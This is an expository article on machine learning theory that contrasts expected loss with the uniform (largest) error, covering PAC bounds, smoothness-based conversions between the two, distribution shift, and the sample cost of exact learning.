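# Average error and largest error in machine learning: expected loss, the uniform norm, and when each guarantee is enough

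## What expected loss and the uniform norm measure

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives examples, each an input paired with an output, and constructs from them a function that should also give good outputs for new inputs. The unknown function that the program tries to reproduce is called the target function. The two main measures of the learned function's error are the expected loss, which averages the error over the inputs that are likely to occur, and the uniform norm of the error, which is the largest error over all inputs. Researchers in statistical learning theory work mostly with the average, while those in approximation theory and numerical analysis often work with the largest error. The two values can differ greatly for the same learned function.

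Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a neural network to reproduce the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). They used a ReLU network, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the whole network computes a continuous function made of straight pieces. It had 22 layers of width 50, with about 51,000 adjustable weights. They trained it on the function's values at 1,000 random points in an interval of length one, going through the data 5,000 times. They then compared the network with the target function at 2^24 (about 16.8 million) random points. The average absolute error was 0.0028, and the largest was 0.19, about 68 times the average.

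The target takes values from about −1 to about 2, so the average error is roughly 0.1% of that range and the largest error about 6%. The faster of the target's two oscillations repeats every 0.126 units, so each cycle contains about 126 samples, and sparse data do not obviously explain the difference. Errors of 0.1 or more occupy at most 2.8% of the interval, because a larger share alone would raise the average above 0.0028. This is one run of one standard training method, and better training might well have done better on this target. The theorems in the same paper address what any method at all can achieve.

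### Loss, expected loss and the generalisation gap

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, with larger numbers for worse predictions. If the learned function h predicts h(x) and the correct output, or label, is y, the squared loss is (h(x) − y)². The zero-one loss, which suits classification, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose that pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution D, and that the learner receives m of them, drawn independently. Two averages then matter:

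training loss of h = (1/m) · [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

expected loss of h = the mean of loss(h(x), y) for a new pair (x, y) drawn from D

The learner can compute the training loss but not the expected loss, because D is unknown. With the zero-one loss, the expected loss is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input. The expected loss is also called the "risk", "population loss" or "true loss", and the training loss is also called the "empirical risk" or "sample loss" (Sutherland, 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory*).

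Expected loss minus training loss is the generalisation gap. A function can have a small gap and still predict poorly, as a set of polynomial fits in Sutherland's lecture notes shows. The data are a few noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on fresh ones. A polynomial of degree 14 passes almost exactly through the training points, with an error of 0.00, but has an error of about 778,000 on fresh ones, and its large gap is a sign of overfitting. The best constant function has an error of 1.85 on the training points and 1.16 on fresh ones, so its gap is negative, but it still predicts much worse than the degree 3 polynomial.

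The term "generalisation error" is used inconsistently. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, lists two meanings: the error rate on new data, and the difference between that rate and the error rate on the training data. The survey *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) uses the first meaning, and *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses the second. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, use the term for the largest such difference over a set of candidate functions, as does the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). Berner and Grohs later used it for expected loss in their paper with Voigtlaender. From here on, generalisation error means expected loss, and the generalisation gap means the difference between expected and training loss.

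### The L^p errors and the uniform norm

Leave noise aside for the moment, so that every label is exactly the value u(x) of the target function u. The pointwise error at x is |h(x) − u(x)|. For any number p ≥ 1, the L^p error is

(mean of |h(x) − u(x)|^p)^(1/p),

where the mean runs over inputs drawn from the chosen distribution. With p = 1 this is the average absolute error, and with p = 2 it is the root mean square error, whose square is the expected squared loss. Raising the errors to a higher power gives the large ones more weight, so the L^p error can only grow or stay the same as p increases. Its limit as p goes to infinity is the uniform norm, also known as the L^∞ norm or sup norm.

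Strictly, the uniform norm of the error is the smallest number M such that |h(x) − u(x)| ≤ M for all x outside some set of probability zero. A single point has probability zero under the uniform distribution on an interval, so a function could be very wrong at one point without changing the norm. This cannot happen when h and u are continuous. If the error exceeds M at one point, it also exceeds M throughout a small ball around that point, and the ball has positive probability, which contradicts the definition of M. ReLU networks are continuous, so for a continuous target the uniform norm is the largest error. The argument requires a distribution that gives every ball positive probability, as the uniform distribution on a cube does. A distribution of photographs or sentences may assign probability zero to whole regions of the input space, and the norm then places no limit on the error in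 those regions.

Expected loss and the uniform norm treat a rare error differently. Suppose h agrees with u everywhere except on a set of probability one in a million, where it is off by 1.

- The L^1 error is 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001.
- The L^2 error is the square root of 0.000001 × 1², which is 0.001.
- For general p the L^p error is 10^(−6/p), hence 0.1 for p = 6 and about 0.5 for p = 20.
- The uniform error is 1.

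Consider one function that is off by 1 on a set of inputs with probability one in a million and exact elsewhere, and another that is off by a millionth at every input. The two have the same L^1 error, although the second is far better for most purposes. The first function's L^2 error is a thousand times as large as the second's, and its error in the uniform norm is a million times as large.

Testing on random inputs is a poor way to find such a spike. A test set of 10,000 inputs misses it with probability 99%, and a test set of a million still misses it with probability 37%. A miss becomes very unlikely only at sizes like the 16.8 million points that Berner and his coauthors used, and even then the largest error on the test points is only a lower bound for the largest error overall. A region that makes up a millionth of the input space can also be wide when there are many variables. In one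 dimension it is a millionth of the interval, but with 20 input variables, a cube that spans half the range of every variable fills 2^(−20) of the space, just under a millionth.

### Three meanings of "uniform"

The word "uniform" has three technical uses in this field. They differ in what the word ranges over.

| Term | Ranges over | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform accuracy ε | inputs x | the error of the learned function is at most ε at every x |
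| Uniform convergence | candidate functions h | training loss and expected loss are close for every h at once |
| Distribution-free guarantee | distributions D | the same number of samples suffices whatever D is |

Uniform convergence answers a difficulty about luck. For a function fixed in advance, the training loss is an average of independent terms and lies close to the expected loss, typically within a distance of order 1/√m. A learner, however, picks its function after seeing the data, and may pick one whose training loss is low by chance. The standard remedy is to bound the gap for all candidates together, because the bound then covers whichever one the learner picks. For a finite set of N candidates and a loss between 0 and 1, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* derives that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, no candidate has a gap larger than

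√[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)].

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.014 for a single function and 0.030 for a million functions. Guarding against luck therefore takes relatively few samples when the set of candidates is moderate, but many for large networks if one merely counts the candidates. By Sutherland's calculation from a similar bound, a network that occupies 100 megabytes would need about 28 billion samples to guarantee an expected loss within 20 percentage points of the best available. Sharper tools than counting exist, but Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, judge it still unclear whether explanations of this type apply to practical neural networks at all. Both quantities in the bound, training loss and expected loss, are averages over inputs, and the supremum is taken over functions rather than individual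 inputs x.

The theory's classical guarantees combine uniform convergence with freedom from assumptions about D. The standard form is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. A learner PAC learns a target class, a set of functions known in advance to contain the target, if for every ε and δ there is a number m such that, for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs, m samples bring the expected loss down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ. Sutherland calls the requirement on distributions "an extremely worst-case kind of notion". The guarantee still does not cover each individual input, because the samples and the test inputs come from the same distribution.

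*Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives the example of someone who keeps a database of coffees and their quality to predict the quality of new ones, but never buys coffee that costs less than one euro. No method can learn from this database how good cheap coffee is. This does not increase the expected loss, because the person won't buy cheap coffee in future either. Similarly, the guarantee can hold for every distribution because inputs that are rare in training are equally rare in the test.

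Two functions from the paper by Ebtekar and colleagues allow an exact version of the argument. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and all arithmetic is modulo 19, so that only the remainder after division by 19 counts. Let

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The functions agree at 4, 8 and 11 and differ at the other 16 inputs. At 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. Suppose the target class contains only these two functions, and the learner returns whichever one fits the samples, or f₁ if both fit. Let q be the probability under D of the 16 inputs where the functions differ. Under the zero-one loss, a wrong choice has an expected loss of exactly q. The learner can choose wrongly only if all m samples miss those 16 inputs, which has probability (1 − q)^m. If q is at most 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.01 whichever function the learner returns. If q is larger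 than 0.01, the probability of a wrong choice with 300 samples is below 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So 300 samples guarantee an expected loss of at most 1% with 95% confidence, for both targets and every distribution. Uniform convergence also holds, because the class has only two functions.

Now let the target be f₂ and q be 0.001. With probability 0.999^300, about 74%, the 300 samples contain only the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The learner then returns f₁, which is wrong at 16 of the 19 inputs, including 0. The PAC guarantee still holds, because those 16 inputs together turn up on average once in a thousand draws.

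The problem is worse if the target class includes every function from these 19 inputs to these 19 outputs. After the three observations at 4, 8 and 11, each possible value at 0 is then compatible with the same number of functions, 19^15 or about 15 quintillion. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general statement, one of the No Free Lunch theorems, by counting. Any guarantee at an input outside the sample has to come from prior knowledge about the target, whether the guarantee concerns the average or the maximum error.

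### The worst input and the worst distribution

Let ℓ(x) be the loss of a fixed learned function at the input x. The largest expected loss over all input distributions ρ equals the largest loss ℓ(x) over all inputs x.

An average never exceeds the largest of the values that go into it, so no ρ has an expected loss above the largest ℓ(x).

If ρ puts all its probability on a single input x, the expected loss under ρ is ℓ(x), so some choice of ρ makes the expected loss as close as we like to the supremum of ℓ.

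In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) use this identity to equate correctness on every input with worst-case generalisation to a new distribution. A function has uniform accuracy ε exactly when its average error is at most ε under every input distribution, so long as the target stays fixed. The function with the one-in-a-million spike has an average error of 0.000001 under the original distribution, but 1 for a user whose inputs all fall on the spike. For the network in the experiment, the average error could rise from 0.0028 to about 0.19.

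The PAC guarantee and the identity both refer to "every distribution", but in the PAC guarantee the training samples follow the same distribution as the test inputs, whatever it is, while in the identity only the test distribution changes, after training has finished. A learner can therefore satisfy the PAC requirement with a few hundred samples, as in the example modulo 19, and still fail completely when the test distribution shifts towards inputs it never saw.

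Requiring the target to stay fixed limits where the identity applies. If a bank changes its definition of a suspicious transaction, the correct outputs change for the same inputs, and even uniform accuracy against the old definition does not guarantee accuracy under the new one. The identity also covers the most extreme shifts, including those that concentrate on one point. Berner and colleagues, in their paper on ReLU networks, list changes of distribution among the applications that call for uniform accuracy. Uniform accuracy is needed if nothing is known about the new distribution, but a weaker guarantee is enough if the size of the change can be bounded.

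### Noisy labels

In most real data, the input does not determine the label. For example, two patients with identical records may recover at different speeds. There is then no function u with y = u(x), so it is unclear what the error should be measured against.

For squared loss the answer is the regression function r, where r(x) is the mean of the labels that occur with input x. Write the difference between prediction and label as

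h(x) − y = (h(x) − r(x)) + (r(x) − y)

and square both sides. The cross term averages to zero, since the labels at x have mean r(x). What remains is

expected squared loss of h = mean of (h(x) − r(x))² + mean of (r(x) − y)².

Berner, Grohs and colleagues state this decomposition in their 2021 survey. The last term is the Bayes risk, which does not depend on h and so is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. The other term is the squared L^2 distance from h to r, so r serves as the target function.

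Label noise can almost be ignored when comparing average errors, because the Bayes risk adds the same constant to every predictor's score without changing their ranking. But if the noise is normally distributed, it can be arbitrarily large, so the largest difference between prediction and label is infinite even for a perfect predictor. György and colleagues average over the labels at each input, so the largest loss at any input still equals the largest expected loss under any distribution of inputs. However, the loss at x then includes the variance of the noise at x, and the input with the largest loss may just have the noisiest labels. It is therefore more useful to require that |h(x) − r(x)| be at most ε for every x.

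In classification with labels +1 and −1, the best possible classifier predicts the more frequent label at each input. Predicting the other label raises the probability of error by 0.02 where the labels split 51 to 49, and by 1 where the label is certain. Requiring agreement with the best classifier at every input would treat both departures alike, although the first hardly matters, so it makes sense to require agreement only where one label clearly predominates.

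Noise also makes rare errors harder to see in a test score. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 at every input. The regression function then has an expected squared loss of 0.25, and a function that differs from it by 1 on a set of inputs with probability one in a million has an expected squared loss of 0.250001.

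## When a small average error limits the largest error

A learned function can have a tiny average error and a large maximum error only if its error rises and falls again within a very small part of the input space. If some property of the error function e(x) = h(x) − u(x) rules out such narrow spikes, a large error at one input comes with sizeable errors at many others, which raise the average. A small average error then guarantees a small maximum error. The bound on the maximum error depends on how narrow a spike can be and how much probability lies under it.

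### Finite input sets

If there are only finitely many inputs, a spike cannot be narrower than a single input. An input x with probability p(x) contributes p(x)·|e(x)| to the average absolute error, so |e(x)| is at most the average divided by p(x). Hence

largest error ≤ average absolute error / smallest input probability.

The two sides are equal when the error is zero on every input except the least likely one. For the L^2 error, the divisor is the square root of the smallest probability.

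This bound needs no assumption about e, but it is useful only for small input sets. With 19 equally likely inputs, the largest error is at most 19 times the average. If each input consists of 20 yes-or-no values, there are 2^20 possible inputs, and the factor is about a million when they are equally likely. When the inputs vary continuously, each one typically has probability zero, so the bound does not limit the largest error.

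### Linear models

Linear functions have no spikes. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, use them as the standard case in which average and uniform error are equivalent. Let each input be a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1. If the target and the learned function are both linear, the error function is e(x) = w·x, where w is the difference between their coefficient vectors. Let Σ be the second-moment matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the mean of xᵢxⱼ, and let λ be its smallest eigenvalue. Then

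(L^2 error)² = mean of (w·x)² = wᵀΣw ≥ λ|w|².

The vector x has length at most √d, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |e(x)| ≤ √d·|w| for every x. Combining the two yields

L^2 error ≤ largest error ≤ √(d/λ) × L^2 error.

For the uniform distribution on the cube, λ is 1/12 when there are two or more variables, so the factor is √(12d). With ten variables, an L^2 error of 0.001 guarantees a largest error of at most 0.011.

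The factor becomes large when some combination of inputs hardly varies in the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors that measure the same quantity, and their root-mean-square difference is 0.01. The error function e(x) = 0.1·(x₁ − x₂) has an L^2 norm of 0.001, but at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the error is 0.1. That input hardly ever occurs while both sensors work, but it may well occur when one fails.

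The same reasoning covers every model that is a weighted sum of n fixed functions, polynomials among them. Choose these functions b₁, …, bₙ so that the mean of bᵢbⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. If e is also such a sum, the best possible conversion factor is the largest value of

√(b₁(x)² + … + bₙ(x)²).

The sum under the root has mean n, so the factor is at least √n. *Sampling Projections in the Uniform Norm* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz to show that, for every such model, some distribution of inputs brings the factor arbitrarily close to √n.

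For polynomials of degree up to 14 in one variable, where n is 15, the factor depends heavily on the distribution. Under the uniform distribution it is 15, because a polynomial can shoot up at the ends of the interval, where few samples fall. Under a distribution that puts more samples near the ends (with density proportional to 1/√(1 − x²) on the interval from −1 to 1), the factor is √29, or about 5.4. Under the best distribution it is about 3.9. Someone who can choose the sample points, as in a computer simulation, can therefore get a better uniform guarantee from the same L^2 error.

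The factor can grow quickly with the number of variables. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) derive a factor of (r + 1)^d for polynomials of degree up to r in each of d variables, under the uniform distribution on a box. For polynomials of degree up to 3 in each of ten variables, this is 4^10, or about a million. If the total degree is instead limited to 3, the same calculation gives only about 72.

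A real target rarely belongs exactly to the model's set of functions. *Sampling Recovery in L2 and Other Norms* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a term to its error bound for the part of the target that the model cannot represent. The bound is useful if this part shrinks fast enough as n grows.

### Error functions of limited steepness

A neural network is not a weighted sum of fixed functions, because training changes the functions as well as the weights. We can instead limit how steep the error function e is. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit cube in d dimensions, and measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose also that e has Lipschitz constant K, which means that the values of e at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs.

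Let the largest error be ε, reached at x₀, with ε ≤ K. At distance t from x₀ the error is still at least ε − Kt, so it cannot fall to zero before distance ε/K. The average is lowest when x₀ is a corner, since a corner has the least space around it. The points within distance t of a corner fill a smaller cube of volume t^d. Integrating over the distance gives

(L^2 error)² ≥ ∫ (ε − Kt)² · d·t^(d−1) dt = 2ε^(d+2) / (K^d (d+1)(d+2)),

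where t runs from 0 to ε/K. Solved for the largest error, this is

ε ≤ [ (d+1)(d+2)/2 · K^d · (L^2 error)² ]^(1/(d+2)).

No better bound is possible from K and the L^2 error alone, because a function that falls from a corner with slope K until it reaches zero satisfies it with equality. For K = 1 the formula gives these values:

| Input variables | Largest error possible with L^2 error 0.001 | L^2 error that guarantees a largest error of 0.1 |
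|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.2 × 10^(−7) |
| 20 | 0.68 | 6.6 × 10^(−13) |

A small L^2 error gives a good bound on the largest error in one dimension, but in ten dimensions an L^2 error of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.45 at some point. That is large for a function with K = 1, which can vary by at most 1 over the whole cube. The bound weakens because a spike of limited steepness is narrow in every direction, so its volume shrinks exponentially with the number of variables and it adds little to the average error.

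If ε exceeds K, the error is at least ε − K everywhere in the cube, so ε is at most K plus the L^2 error. A constant error is the extreme case. Wiederhold and colleagues prove a version for boxes of any shape, with an extra term proportional to the L^2 error to cover this situation. Their version also allows functions that are steeper over short distances than any Lipschitz function.

The experiment by Berner and colleagues, in which a network had an average absolute error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, is consistent with this. In one dimension, the same argument shows that the average absolute error is at least ε²/(2K), so the error function must have had a slope of 6 or more somewhere. This is unsurprising, since the target itself has slopes of up to about 34. If the network was no steeper than the target, K was at most 68, and the measured average would have allowed a largest error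 of up to 0.62.

### Smoother error functions

Limits on higher derivatives make spikes wider still. Say that e has smoothness α if its derivatives up to order α are bounded, with a suitable definition for fractional α, and let M bound the size of e and of all these derivatives. The Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, in the form that Ding and colleagues use, is

largest error ≤ C · M^(d/(2α+d)) · (L^2 error)^(2α/(2α+d)),

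where C does not depend on e. A rough calculation explains the exponents. A spike of height ε and width r has derivatives of order α of size about ε/r^α, so r must be at least about (ε/M)^(1/α). Its squared L^2 norm is about ε²r^d. Putting the smallest possible r into this expression and solving for ε gives the inequality. The same exponents follow from the general condition on the parameters in *Fractional and anisotropic Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequalities with applications* (2026).

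The exponent of the L^2 error depends only on the ratio of α to d. When α is much larger than d, the exponent is close to 1, and the bound on the largest error shrinks almost in proportion to the L^2 error. For example, with ten variables, an L^2 error of 0.001 and M = 1, and ignoring C, the bound is 0.32 for α = 1, 0.03 for α = 5 and 0.002 for α = 50.

High smoothness helps only if M stays moderate. For example, the αth derivative of sin(50x) reaches 50^α. If the error function has derivatives of that size, the factor containing M approaches 50^(d/2) as α grows, which is about 7 for one variable and more than 300 million for ten.

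The slope of a ReLU network jumps where two linear pieces meet. The error function has these kinks even if the target is very smooth, so the inequality applies only with α up to about 1. Suppose the L^2 error falls like n^(−1/2) as the number n of samples grows. The bound on the largest error then falls like n^(−α/(2α+d)), which approaches n^(−1/(d+2)) as α approaches 1. The Lipschitz calculation gives the same rate. Halving the L^2 error takes four times as many samples, but halving the bound on the largest error takes 2^(d+2) times as many, or 4,096 times for ten variables. This exponential growth with the number of variables is an instance of the curse of dimensionality.

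A lower bound comes close to this slow upper bound, so the slow rate is not merely due to a weak proof. Ding and colleagues consider ReLU networks of suitable size that minimise the squared loss on noisy samples. They prove that, for the worst target and noise, the expected largest error falls no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)), even though the inputs are uniform on the cube, the noise is bounded, the target is smooth and the networks have a common Lipschitz constant. The same networks can reach the best possible L^2 rate. For a target with ten bounded derivatives in ten variables, that rate is n^(−1/3), while the largest error falls no faster than n^(−1/11). With a million samples, and ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 and 0.28. The result covers one training method, and networks with smooth units can do better on some targets.

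### The steepness of real targets and networks

The constants K and M describe the error function, so they depend on both the target and the model. If u and h have Lipschitz constants K₁ and K₂, their difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most K₁ + K₂. Limiting the network's constants alone does not bound the largest error, because the target may have a spike that the network misses.

The limit on how steep the target can be has to come from prior knowledge, such as the physics of the system, because the target may be steeper between the samples than the samples show. In classification, the assumption fails if the target is the label itself, because the label jumps at the boundary between two classes. It can hold only for a quantity that varies gradually, such as the probability of each class.

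The network can be inspected, but computing its exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that no efficient algorithm exists for arbitrary networks. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and a simple lower bound is the steepest slope at the training points. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked both bounds during training. In two ReLU networks on a small digit-recognition task, the lower bound grew by factors of 63 and 40. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound.

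Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is more realistic than the upper bound. In a two-dimensional example, where they could check a million points across the whole input region, the steepest slope they found was 144. The lower bound was 136 and the upper bound was 389. The slope was greatest near the boundaries between classes, where training points also lie. This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but converting a small average error into a uniform guarantee requires an upper bound.

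Training can also enforce a small Lipschitz bound, but this lowers accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. The network's internal values stayed small on real text, so its actual steepness there was probably far lower, but the provable bound is too large to turn a small average error into a useful limit on the largest error. Test accuracy is also a poor guide to these bounds. In their experiments on small images, two networks with about 45% accuracy had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8.

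With many variables, even a Lipschitz bound of 10 is too weak to turn a small average error into a useful limit on the largest error. If the error function has K = 10 in ten variables, the largest error can be about 3 even when the L^2 error is 0.001. Lipschitz bounds can also be used to check a given network around particular inputs, which need not involve an average error.

### Regions with little data

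The calculations on the cube also assumed uniformly distributed inputs. If the probability density is instead at least some c > 0 everywhere, the squared L^2 error is at least c times its value under the uniform distribution, so the bound on the largest error still holds with a larger constant. Ding and colleagues make this assumption for their positive results on smooth networks.

For other distributions the argument works locally. An error of ε at x implies an error of at least ε/2 at every input within distance ε/(2K), and therefore

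(L^2 error)² ≥ (ε²/4) × probability of an input within distance ε/(2K) of x.

If that probability is close to zero, a small L^2 error says almost nothing about x.

Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and their density is only 0.00001 from 0.4 to 0.6, so that this fifth of the interval has a total probability of two in a million. Suppose also that the error is zero outside this region and rises with slope 1 from each end of it to a peak of 0.1 at the midpoint. The L^2 error is then 0.00008. Under the uniform distribution, the same function would have an L^2 error of 0.026.

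No learner can avoid such an error for every target. With probability 82%, a set of 100,000 samples contains no input from the gap. The data then fit at least two targets, as in the example modulo 19. Both are zero outside the gap and have slopes between −1 and 1, but one rises to 0.1 at the midpoint and the other falls to −0.1. Any prediction at the midpoint is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. A learner that knows K = 1 can limit its error to about half the width of the gap, but only samples inside the gap could reduce it further.

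Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, make this dependence on density precise for noisy data in one dimension. Their learner chooses, among all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, the one with the smallest squared loss on n samples. If the density p does not vary too abruptly, the error at x is of order t, where t solves

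t² × probability of an input within distance t of x = (log n)/n.

Where the density is smooth and not too low, t is of order (log n / (n·p(x)))^(1/3). Here n·p(x) acts as the local number of samples, so reducing the density to an eighth doubles the error. If the density falls to zero at a point in proportion to the squared distance from it, the error there is of order (log n / n)^(1/5). Ignoring constants, the error with a million samples is 0.11 at that point and 0.024 where the density is 1. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov also prove that no method can improve on the local rate t by more than a constant factor.

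Low density matters most when a model moves to a new setting. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov give the example of a model that is trained on data from one hospital to predict patients' responses to a drug, then used in another hospital with a different mix of ages. If no kind of patient is more than C times as common in the second hospital as in the first, the mean squared error, measured against the true average response, grows by at most a factor of C. This bound holds however steep the model's predictions or the true average response are. If the second hospital treats patients of an age absent from the first, no finite C exists, so the bound does not apply.

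## Few errors against no errors on a finite set of inputs

A limit on steepness helps because a large error at one input then means there are also errors at nearby inputs. Yes/no functions on bit strings have no such limit. The answer can flip when a single bit changes, so a learned rule can be wrong at one input and right at all the others. This makes bit strings the simplest setting for comparing the number of samples a learner needs to make few errors with the number it needs to make none.

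A building has 20 sensors and an alarm. Some sensors are triggers, and the alarm sounds whenever at least one trigger is on. An input is a string of 20 bits, one per sensor, with 1 for "on". The learner sees inputs together with the alarm's response to each, and has to find the rule. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs and the same number of possible rules, one for each set of triggers.

### Samples needed for a small average error

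One simple learner starts by treating all 20 sensors as triggers. Each time the alarm stays silent, the learner removes every sensor that was on. The rule that remains fits all the samples. The course notes *Lecture 24* (2025) use this procedure for a slightly larger class of rules and give the standard bound for any learner whose output fits all the samples.

Let H be a finite target class, with |H| members, and suppose the labels have no noise. Call a function in H bad if its expected loss is above ε. A bad function agrees with the target on a random input with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees on all n independent samples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions. The probability that any of them fits all the samples is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εn), and this is no larger than δ if

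n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many samples, every function in H that fits the data has an expected loss of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the alarm, 1,686 samples, or 0.16% of the number of possible readings, are enough to guarantee an expected loss of at most 1% with 95% confidence. With 100 sensors, 7,231 samples are enough, although the number of possible readings rises to about 10^30.

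The uniform convergence bound for finite classes gives a sample size of about 88,000 in the 20-sensor case, because it divides by ε² instead of ε. It must also hold for noisy labels, where a learner has to estimate and compare error rates. Without noise, a single mismatch rules a function out.

The bound holds for every input distribution because, as in the coffee example, inputs too rare to appear in the samples add little to the average error. Suppose sensors 1 to 19 are triggers, sensor 20 is not, and sensor 20 is on by itself once in 100,000 readings. A sample of 1,686 readings will almost certainly miss that case, so the simple learner will keep treating sensor 20 as a trigger, which adds 0.00001 to its expected loss.

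Many target classes are infinite, so ln|H| is no use for them. One such class is the linear classifiers, which answer "yes" when w·x + b ≥ 0, for some weight vector w and offset b. (The alarm rules are linear classifiers with weight 1 for each trigger, weight 0 for the other sensors and b = −1/2.) The usual replacement for ln|H| is the VC dimension V, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Sutherland proves that V = d + 1 for linear classifiers with d input variables. The string of d zeros and the d strings with a single 1 form a set of this size. A linear classifier produces any desired pattern on them if b is 1/2 or −1/2, according to the answer for the zero string, and each weight is 1 or −1, according to the answer for its own string.

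By the VC version of the bound in *Lecture 24*, any learner that fits the data needs a number of samples of order

(V·ln(V/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), Steve Hanneke removed the logarithm that multiplies V by using a learner that takes a majority vote among several functions. The number of examples this learner needs is of order (V + ln(1/δ))/ε, which matches a lower bound from 1989. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet et al., 2020) proves that for linear classifiers, the maximum-margin classifier, or support vector machine, achieves the same order without a vote. This classifier separates the two kinds of examples by the plane that lies as far as possible from the nearest example on either side.

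Reaching an expected loss of 1/d therefore takes on the order of d² samples. Another bound in Sutherland's notes gives a definite number for 20 bits. It states that a class with VC dimension V produces at most (em/V)^V patterns on m inputs, where e is 2.718…. With m = 2^20 and V = 21, there are at most about 2^358 different linear classifiers on 20-bit strings. The bound for finite classes then guarantees an expected loss of at most 5% with 95% confidence from about 5,000 samples.

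These rates assume that the target belongs to the target class. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption but keep the labels free of noise. Their learner's error only has to be within ε of the error of the best function in the class. If no two functions in the class differ on more than K inputs, the number of training examples needed is at most of order K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on V and δ. If there is no such K, the number needed is at least of order 1/ε², as with noisy labels. Their learner stores the training examples and repeats their labels, so it is correct on every input it has seen, but an exact learner must also be correct on all the inputs it has not seen.

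### Exact learning

Angluin (1988) set out the stricter criterion in *Queries and Concept Learning*. A method exactly identifies a target if it always stops and its only guess is a rule that equals the target on every input, with no error tolerance ε. György and colleagues call the same goal, a largest loss of zero, exact learning. A learner that depends on random samples can reach it only with high probability, because the samples might all be the same input.

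In one of Angluin's examples, the rule to learn is which of two poker hands wins. A straight flush beats four of a kind, but the two meet in only about one in 145 million random deals. A player who gets only this comparison wrong is right in practically every deal, but has not learned the rule exactly. The player would need about 100 million random deals to have an even chance of seeing the comparison.

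György and colleagues prove that linear classifiers on bit strings have the same difficulty. Their Proposition 3.1 compares the function that is 0 everywhere with the function that is 1 at the string of d zeros and 0 elsewhere. Under the uniform distribution, a sample is the zero string with probability 2^(−d). Until the zero string is drawn, every label is 0 under either function, so no learner can tell the two functions apart. A learner therefore needs on the order of 2^d samples.

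For d = 20, the probability that n samples all miss the zero string is (1 − 2^(−20))^n. This falls to one half at n = ln 2 × 2^20, or roughly 727,000 draws. A 95% chance of seeing the string takes 3.14 million draws, about three times the number of inputs, because random draws repeat. For d = 100, a 50% chance of seeing it takes about 9 × 10^29 draws. About 5,000 samples were enough for an expected loss of 5% over all linear classifiers on 20 bits and all distributions. For this pair under the uniform distribution, a small average error takes no samples, since the wrong choice has an expected loss of about one in a million.

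The alarm has the same problem. The rule with all 20 sensors as triggers and the rule with only the first 19 differ on a single reading, the one where only sensor 20 is on.

### The cost depends on the closest pair of candidates

Theorem 3.2 in the same paper generalises this to any class and any input distribution. Let h and h′ be two candidates in the target class, and let p be the probability that a random input falls in their disagreement region, the set of inputs where they give different answers.

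As in the example modulo 19, all n samples miss the region with probability (1 − p)^n. When this happens, the learner returns the same function for both targets, so it is wrong for at least one. The failure probabilities for targets h and h′ therefore sum to at least (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np. If n is below 1/(2p), the sum is at least 1/2, so one of the two probabilities is at least 1/4. The bound is strongest for the pair of candidates with the smallest p.

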